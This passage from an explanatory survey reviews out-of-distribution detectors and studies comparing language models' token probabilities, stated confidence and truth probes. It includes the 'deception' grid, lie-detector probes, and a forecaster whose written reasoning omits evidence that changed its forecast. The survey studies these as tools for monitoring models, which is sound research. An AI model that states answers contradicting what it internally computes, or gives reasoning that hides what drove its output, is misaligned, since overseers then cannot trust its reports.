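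### Later comparisons

ViM has done less well on larger benchmarks. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared 19 methods that can be applied to a network already trained on ImageNet-1K, and found that none was best on every dataset. They divided the unfamiliar images into a harder "near" group and an easier "far" group. ViM came third on the far group, with an AUROC of 0.927 against 0.852 for the softmax probability. It came fourteenth on the near group, where its AUROC of 0.721 was lower than the softmax probability's 0.760.

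A detector's choice of distance can matter more than whether it includes the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance does badly on some networks, and Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced this to the lengths of the feature vectors. The distance assumes that each class forms a cloud of the same shape, but the lengths vary far more than this assumption allows. On the affected networks, the detector treats images with short feature vectors as ordinary, even when they are anomalous. Plain black or single-colour images are typical examples because they activate the network only weakly.

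Müller and Hein propose dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. For one transformer, this cut the miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of images that people had checked to make sure they contained no known classes. The same network also detected all 17 kinds of artificial noise image after the change, having previously failed on 10 of them.

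They then compared detectors on 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports a separate comparison on NINCO. The table gives the average miss rate for each comparison. The relative distances are the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the training data as a whole.

| Detector | 44 networks, five sets | NINCO comparison |
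|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 51.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 42.1% |

In both comparisons, the best detector uses only the features. ViM combines the features with the class scores and has a higher miss rate. Class scores could still help, because ViM also measures unfamiliarity differently and doesn't normalise the vectors. A fairer test would add the class scores to the normalised distance. The average ranking also doesn't hold for every network. On DINOv2, which was trained mostly without labels, ViM had the lowest miss rate in the NINCO comparison, at 35.2%.

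Results in *MahaVar* (2026) fit the same pattern. On a standard ResNet-50, ViM's average AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.665 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. On two transformers, a new distance-based score had a higher average than every other method in the comparison, including ViM.

Even the best detectors miss most images that closely resemble known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation images for wrongly labelled ones that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They found 655, including a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". They then tested 21 detectors, including ViM, on these images, using eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The lowest miss rate was 64.4%, for the relative Mahalanobis++ distance on a network with seven billion parameters. A form of Mahalanobis++ was the best detector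 on six of the eight networks.

These benchmarks also differ in what a detector should flag. A drawing of a dog differs from the photographs in the training data, but "dog" is still the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues added drawings, blurred images and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ordinary images, the near-group AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. The detectors were flagging changes of style that the classifier might have handled. *MM++* (2026), which combines features from several layers, instead treats some of the same images as unfamiliar and counts flagging them as correct.

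### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived, because neither distances nor class scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance shows whether the input has unusual features, and a class score shows whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, which need not include what separates all of them from everything else.

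In their simplest demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified these correctly 95% of the time, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The class scores are computed from the same features, so they can't separate the dogs from the cats either. Comparing the scores with the features doesn't help, because both indicate a cat.

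To measure how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar features. A real detector never has such labels, so they treat this classifier's error as the lowest that any feature-based detector could achieve. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unfamiliar classes, the error was still above 5% for the largest network they tested.

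Many detectors fall well short of that limit because they put weight on the wrong feature directions. Keeping only the directions most useful for finding a given set of unfamiliar images improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so choosing which directions to keep requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

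Output confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which lowers a network's confidence in any one class. Output confidence distinguished these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also assign as much confidence to photographs of striped surfaces as to familiar images. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, the softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

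Li and colleagues also tested combinations. They put the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax probability on a common scale and added them. This helped some networks on textures but gave no clear benefit on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently outperform simpler methods either.

This objection has several partial answers. The most direct is that better distance measures have removed much of the error. Müller and Hein nearly halved one network's miss rate on NINCO by normalising its features, without using any examples of unfamiliar images. The limit that Li and colleagues measured applies only to a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, so a nonlinear detector, or one that reads earlier layers, might do better.

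Li and colleagues consider the most natural remedy to be training the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but this has a similar weakness. They tried it with a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Every detector needs some assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, whether the assumption comes from a distance measure or from examples.

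Estimating how probable an input is under the training data has the same problem, because what counts as unfamiliar depends on which differences the user cares about. Li and colleagues describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed would typically assign a dog a probability 100 times lower than a cat, so the dog would look far more suspicious even though both animals are familiar.

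The objection also matters less if the aim is to find unusual processing, because a strange hidden state is then worth investigating wherever the input came from. But a shift detector can only partly replace a detector of mechanistic anomalies, since a model can process a strange input in its normal way. Other approaches have the same ambiguity. For example, Keenan and colleagues found in preliminary tests that functional attribution could also flag shifted images.

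### Models that generate text

Language models can be as confident about unfamiliar text as about familiar text. Li and colleagues examined a version of BART, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on text like its training data. A threshold on its softmax confidence that accepted 95% of this text also accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs taken from image captions and 82.6% of pairs from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia passages. It is debatable whether accepting the caption pairs was a failure, because the task is the same and the model may well have answered correctly.

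For models that write text, the usual output signal is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens in its text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity on summarisation and translation and found it an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input. They also averaged the hidden states over a text and measured the relative Mahalanobis distance of that average. This distance separated familiar from unfamiliar text much better. To decide which outputs to withhold, they ranked them by perplexity and by distance, then added the two ranks. Like ViM, this method combines two warning signs and doesn't check whether they conflict.

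Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, studied a different kind of shift, in which familiar images become harder to see. The study tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two models of about two billion parameters each that write answers to questions about images. Each model was given 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish. The photographs appeared in their original form and with six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution), each at three levels of severity. This made 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

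The study compares the confidence a model expresses in writing with its "internal confidence", the study's term for the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Both measures are forms of stated confidence, and the study uses no evidence from hidden states.

Qwen2-VL's written confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. The table below gives AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

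| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability looks far more useful, but several of the figures depend on very few mistakes. For the original photographs, 0.92 means only that the single wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the correct ones. Ferdous highlights four conditions in which the confidence intervals of the two measures don't overlap, but each has only one wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling the same answers, so they can't show how a different mistake would have ranked.

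The seven conditions with 5 to 13 mistakes are better evidence. Token probability did better in all seven, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.97, against 0.50 to 0.88 for written confidence. These aren't independent tests, because they all use the same 100 photographs. The prompt also included an example answer with a confidence of 85, which may have influenced the written figures.

SmolVLM almost never wrote a confidence figure when Ferdous asked for one. Its token probabilities gave AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96, and many of the intervals were too wide to rule out chance.

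Both measures failed in severe low light, where Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its written confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points and its average token probability by 5.7. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its average token probability fell from 0.935 to 0.838.

Ferdous fitted a correction to Qwen2-VL's written confidence on undamaged photographs, which raised a typical figure of 90% to nearly 99%. This reduced the calibration error on undamaged photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction increased the error from 0.650 to 0.756 because it raised the model's stated confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

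Comparing the two measures wouldn't have revealed the failure either, because both stayed high. Measuring the distance between hidden states might have revealed it if very dark photographs produce unusual features, but it could also have flagged the photographs at half brightness, which Qwen2-VL still got right 99% of the time. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model.

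## Token probabilities against truth probes in GPT-2 and GPT-J

In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that truth probes, which learn to separate true statements from false ones, often judged statements slightly more accurately than the language models' own answers did. Some of the researchers described this difference as lying.

### Probes that outperformed answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a truth probe without any labelled answers. Their method turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and computes a hidden state for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from the first group and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then assigns the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being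 true, and training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from settling on 50% for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

On ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, and the models' own answers averaged 62.8%. Many of these models favoured one answer, so Burns and colleagues also moved each decision threshold until both answers came up equally often. This raised the models' average to 67.2%, closing more than half of the gap without using hidden states. For GPT-J, accuracy was 53.2% for the plain answers, 56.0% for the rebalanced answers and 61.7% for the probe.

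*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested whether a small neural network could tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio and colleagues, 2025), the experiment used two models of about seven billion parameters, and the network was trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth. The models were reading these statements, not making them, so a successful probe shows only that true and false text produce different hidden states, not that hidden states reveal when a model is lying. Servedio and colleagues also object that such studies often rely on synthetic statements, which differ from what models write themselves.

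In a talk on their study, Liu and colleagues use round numbers to explain the inference they tested. If a model is 70% accurate and a probe is 75% accurate, one might conclude that in 5% of cases the model has the truth inside it but outputs something false. However, the accuracies would be the same if only the probe were right on 15% of the questions and only the model were right on 10%.

### Querying and probing the same model

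Liu and colleagues compared token probabilities with truth probes question by question in two open models, GPT2-XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters). Both are far weaker than current models, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. The questions came from BoolQ, SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). SciQ offers several wrong answers per question, but Liu and colleagues kept only one, so every test was a choice between two options.

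To query a model, they took the probabilities it gave to the two options. For BoolQ and CREAK, they rescaled the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to one. If a model gives "true" 3% and "false" 1%, with the rest spread over other words, the query result is 75% for "true".

The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's final hidden state after the model had read the question together with one of the options. Liu and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from each dataset's training split, ran it once for each option, and rescaled the two results in the same way.

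The query and the probe therefore use different hidden states. The query measures how strongly the model predicts an option, which depends on hidden states from before the option is complete. The probe reads a state from after the model has processed the whole option, and recognising a right answer may be easier than predicting one.

Liu and colleagues also combined the two in a weighted average, λ × probe + (1 − λ) × query, and used 500 validation examples from each dataset to choose the weight λ. The accuracies were:

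| Dataset | Model | Query | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The BoolQ results are weak evidence about either method, because about 62% of the answers in that dataset are "yes" and a model could score as well by always answering "yes". On CREAK, the queries were barely more accurate than chance. SciQ is the only dataset on which both methods clearly worked, and combining them helped most there. Liu and colleagues call the gain from combining them on SciQ nearly as large as the probe's lead over the query, but for GPT-J the gain was 1.9 points and the lead was 4.5.

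The gain on SciQ from averaging the query and the probe is evidence that they contain partly different information. We can't use it to draw conclusions about the gap between them, because the average is highest when both give the same option a high score.

The probe also had an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because it was trained on many labelled examples of the task while the model was given none. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Before fine-tuning, the probe had led the model by 12.4 points on CREAK. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so this comparison isn't equal either, but it shows that much of the probe's lead could come from training on the task.

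Later claims of hidden knowledge have the same weakness. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found that a linear regression on hidden states estimated figures such as a county's unemployment better than the models' written answers did, but they too had trained it on known values.

### A grid of two confidences

Average accuracies can't show whether a probe and a query contradict each other or only differ in confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into a grid of nine cells by the query's confidence and the probe's confidence. The grid below uses the earlier question about Sting, whose correct answer is "no". The percentages are invented probabilities of "no", first from the query and then from the probe.

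| | Query confidently wrong | Query uncertain | Query confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" (5%, 95%) | Heterogeneity (50%, 95%) | Agreement (95%, 95%) |
| **Probe uncertain** | Confabulation (5%, 50%) | Both uncertain (50%, 50%) | Heterogeneity (95%, 50%) |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Shared mistake (5%, 5%) | Probe confabulation (50%, 5%) | Probe error (95%, 5%) |

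In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe is close to undecided. The probe may get slightly more of these questions right simply because its confidence is better calibrated. Heterogeneity means that the probe works better on some questions and the query on others, which can only be established across a dataset. "Deception" requires the probe to be confident and right while the query is confident and wrong.

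The disagreement score defined at the start separates confabulation from "deception" only by degree. It can't separate "deception" from probe error, because the formula doesn't include the true answer.

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare. The query was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, and in most disagreements at least one of them was uncertain. The probes were well calibrated. GPT-J's queries were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors.

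Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" to match earlier papers but state that it implies no intention. Deceiving someone involves having a view of what that person believes, and they don't attribute such a view to GPT-2 or GPT-J. They consider a confident contradiction necessary but not sufficient for a model to "believe" one thing and choose to output another.

### From a mismatch to a lie

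Treating a mismatch between the probe and the model's output as a lie requires four assumptions, each of which can be false: that the model uses the information the probe reads, that the probe is right, that the probe and the model are both confident, and that the model had some reason to give a different answer.

A probe can succeed with information that has no influence on the answer. If a model usually gets questions about small villages wrong, a probe can learn to give any answer about a village a low probability, even though the hidden state contains nothing about that particular answer. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the answering model's own hidden states, partly because the models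 tended to fail on the same questions. When only one of the two models was right, the answering model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the prompt alone. They added 7.4 points to predictions of whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. The study attributes this difference to refusal being the model's own decision, which its hidden states must encode, whereas correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world. Even a strong probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires an intervention, such as shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking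 whether the answer changes.

When the probe and the query disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, and how often it is the probe depends on the accuracy of both. If their mistakes were independent, GPT-J's accuracies would imply that the probe was right in 71% of disagreements on CREAK, 60% on SciQ and 51% on BoolQ. These shares would be higher if the two tended to fail on the same questions. On BoolQ, however, a disagreement would be almost no evidence that the model's answer was wrong.

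Probes are even less reliable on material unlike their training data. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a score based only on token probabilities. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

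Some wrong answers are also hard to detect from a model's hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. They found that the hidden states for one kind of fabricated answer largely overlapped with those for correct answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same character.

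Requiring both the token probabilities and the probe to be confident rules out most of the disagreements on BoolQ and SciQ. A model can also be highly confident in an answer because of a fixed bias. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, which looks like hidden knowledge.

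Most of that knowledge was visible in the output. Villuri and colleagues computed the margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was above zero, so the model always answered "YES". A valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.5 would both get "YES", for example. Raising the threshold to about 2.9 separates these two, and it increased overall accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, mainly because it centred the margins on zero.

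This kind of bias may also explain much of the "deception" on CREAK, where GPT-J's answers were no better than chance. If a model confidently answers "true" to nearly every claim, an accurate probe will confidently contradict it on many of the false ones. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and expect a better one to change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

These experiments put no pressure on GPT-2 or GPT-J to mislead anyone. Both had learned only to predict text, so a false answer can be the more likely continuation. Burns and colleagues came closest to testing such pressure by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is better evidence of a gap between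 internal evidence and output than a difference in average accuracy, because changing the output hardly affected the probe's results. The model could still have been imitating the pattern in its prompt, which requires no aim to deceive.

### Hidden knowledge in newer models

Researchers studying later models have mostly stopped using the language of lying and ask whether hidden states contain facts that the outputs don't reveal. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token's hidden state it uses. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the hidden state at "Hartford" is more informative than the one at the end of the sentence. They trained probes on the hidden states at the answer tokens to detect wrong answers by models of seven to eight billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for a version of Mistral and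 0.83 for a version of Llama 3, while the best scores from token probabilities were 0.75 and 0.79, respectively.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the models' usual answers on some kinds of question that the models mostly got wrong. It made little difference on kinds of question that the models already mostly got right.

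Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities. One of their example questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives three scores from Gemma 2 9B. The self-check is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked to judge whether the answer is correct.

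| Answer | Correct | Token probability | Self-check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

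By this definition, the model's internal knowledge of the answer is perfect, which requires only that correct answers score higher than wrong ones, however low all the scores are. But the probe gives "Volvo Buses" only 46.5%, so this case isn't a confident contradiction of the kind Liu and colleagues called "deception".

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In every comparison, the probe ranked more answer pairs correctly than the best output score did, with an average relative gain of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A general bias towards "True" can't explain these results, because it would raise the self-check scores of all the answers to a question and leave their order unchanged.

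The practical gain was smaller. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest token probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. The probe was also trained on labelled answers to the same four types of question, such as who wrote a book or who made a vehicle, while the output scores used no task training.

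In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) removed that advantage by also training a detector on the output side, using the text of the prompt and answer, the token scores and the agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much hidden states added for two models of seven and eight billion parameters. When the models had to recall the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004. The output-side detector was already close to perfect on that task, so there was little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, using both sources gave a real gain, with Llama's hidden states adding 0.039 to the AUROC even though the output-side detector already had the full response.

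Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) originally reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that selecting TruthfulQA answers with a direction in the hidden states was 38 to 52 percentage points more accurate than selecting them by token probabilities. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

Villuri and colleagues found that the extra information in hidden states shrank as models grew. These are their results for three sizes of Qwen3 on the logic task:

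| Parameters | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in its written answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO", but its margins still separated the conclusions almost perfectly. The probe was still somewhat useful, since it gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the middle model judged wrongly.

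Comparing the margin with the probe helps to show why an answer was wrong. If both separate true from false well, the output contains the information and the threshold is probably wrong. If only the probe does, the model has computed information that is missing from its output. If neither does, the model may not have the information at all. Villuri and colleagues also asked the smallest model to check an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither did much better than guessing. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a wider gap than on any of the logic tests.

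## Confidence put into words against probes

Most people who use a language model never see its token probabilities and have to rely on the confidence it states. Several studies from 2026 found that stated confidence often differs from token probabilities and probe readings on ordinary questions, and only part of the difference is predictable enough for a detector to subtract.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found a weak link between written confidence and token probability. Their average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, were worse calibrated than base models, with an average calibration error of 0.287 for written confidence, compared with 0.191.

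Comparing the written number with a probe gives a similar result. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave five Qwen2.5 models questions about facts and mathematics. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree. The correlation between written confidence and the internal signal was 0.086.

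### A forecasting model

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to predict news events. One question was where a court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and states the probability that it is right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

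A forecast of this kind produces a hidden state for every token, and a probe needs to combine them into an input of fixed size. Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Mean pooling averages the hidden states. Attention pooling averages them with learned weights, so some tokens count more than others. Covariance pooling computes two small sets of learned features for each token, multiplies every feature in one set by every feature in the other, and averages the products over the tokens. These averages show which features occur together. Suppose two features each have a value of 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest. Each feature's average is 0.5 in every case, but the average of their product is 0.5 if they always occur on the same tokens and 0 if they never do.

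Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on forecasts with known outcomes to predict whether the answer was right. The attention probes were overconfident. A covariance probe at layer 21 of 36 separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the attention probes did, and was much better calibrated. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
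|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probe halved the forecaster's calibration error, but it was no better than the stated number at telling right answers from wrong ones. It mainly put the same information on a better scale. Replacing each stated figure with how often the model had been right when it gave that figure might have worked equally well. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, this kind of correction gave a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

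On the GLM models, the probes also ranked the answers better than stated confidence did. Some of the written reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. When Sarfati and colleagues excluded these cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an AUROC 0.110 higher than its stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference was 0.055, and its confidence interval included zero.

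### Removing evidence from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflected the evidence that influenced its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the original prompts. For each comparison, they measured how much the stated probability, a probe's reading and the wording of the reasoning changed. To allow for random variation in wording, they also measured how much the reasoning differed between repeated runs of the original prompt.

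In 460 comparisons, removing the article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs. Changes in the forecast had a correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the reasoning, but 0.57 with changes in the probe's reading, which moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time. The probe figures also include 489 cases in which the researchers added a misleading article, so the two correlations don't cover exactly the same cases.

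Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning. However, the stated probability and the probe's reading usually moved together, so comparing them wouldn't have flagged an anomaly. The mismatch was between the forecast and the explanation. Anyone who can remove an article and rerun the prompt can also see the forecast change without a probe. Some of the 107 changes may have been due to chance, because each stated probability was an average of only three runs.

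When the model relied on the misleading articles, it mentioned them much more often. It accepted and cited the false evidence on 81.2% of the 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 12.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

The forecasting probes predicted whether an answer was right. A probe can instead look for something wrong in the material the model is working from, which is closer to anomaly detection. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with two- to four-step arithmetic problems.

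They generated 500 problems and wrote out the steps of each as a conversation in which the model appears to have answered the earlier steps. They then made 900 versions with an error in one of those answers, giving 1,400 traces in total. If the first step is 12 × 8 = 96, for example, the planted answer might be 97 (off by one), 20 (adding instead of multiplying) or 960 (ten times too large). The other two kinds of error were a wrong unit and a percentage taken from the wrong side, such as 70% instead of 30%. All later steps used the wrong value, as they would after a real mistake.

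Goel and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to tell correct conversations from corrupted ones and compared it with six measures based on token probabilities, such as the average uncertainty about the next token. They also tested whether the probe could predict which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Probe, planted error | Best output measure, planted error | Probe, wrong final answer |
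|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, but its score was no higher when the error led to a wrong final answer. The output measures detected the errors poorly. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing, its most uncertain token was usually less uncertain in the corrupted conversations than in the correct ones.

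Written confidence did not help either. When Goel and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the models used only two ratings, and the error rate was about the same for both.

The results on final answers depend on few cases. Goel and colleagues report 258 traces per model for this part of the study, with three versions of each problem, which suggests 86 problems. Qwen3-4B solved 29.1% of the correct versions, or 25 problems, so the planted errors could have spoiled at most 25 answers. The test could have missed some ability of the probe to predict these failures, although all five results are close to 0.5.

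It is also unclear whether the probe detected an error or only unusual text. At layer 0, before the network has done any computation, the token vectors represent only which tokens are present. A probe on their average still reached an AUROC of about 0.91, so much of the difference must be visible in the text itself. Goel and colleagues did find that a probe trained on any four of the five kinds of error detected the remaining kind with an AUROC above 0.91. The probe is therefore less likely to have learned only the signs specific to each kind, but the planted answers could still share some feature of their wording or numbers.

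An alarm based on this probe would go off for 96% to 100% of the conversations that contain a corrupted step, including those in which the model still reached the right answer. This would help someone find out whether the model is working from bad material, but not which answers to reject.

Subtracting the probe's reading from the stated confidence would make the alarm worse, because the model's rating carries no information about correctness. Suppose the probe gives two conversations a 5% chance of being free of errors, and the model rates its answers 10 in one and 0 in the other. The first conversation would show a large mismatch and the second almost none, although both are equally likely to be corrupted.

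Goel and colleagues also tried replacing the corrupted step with a new answer from the model. The share of conversations that set off the probe fell to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. Most of the wrong answers therefore probably had causes other than the planted error, which is unsurprising because the models solved fewer than a third of the problems even when no errors were planted.

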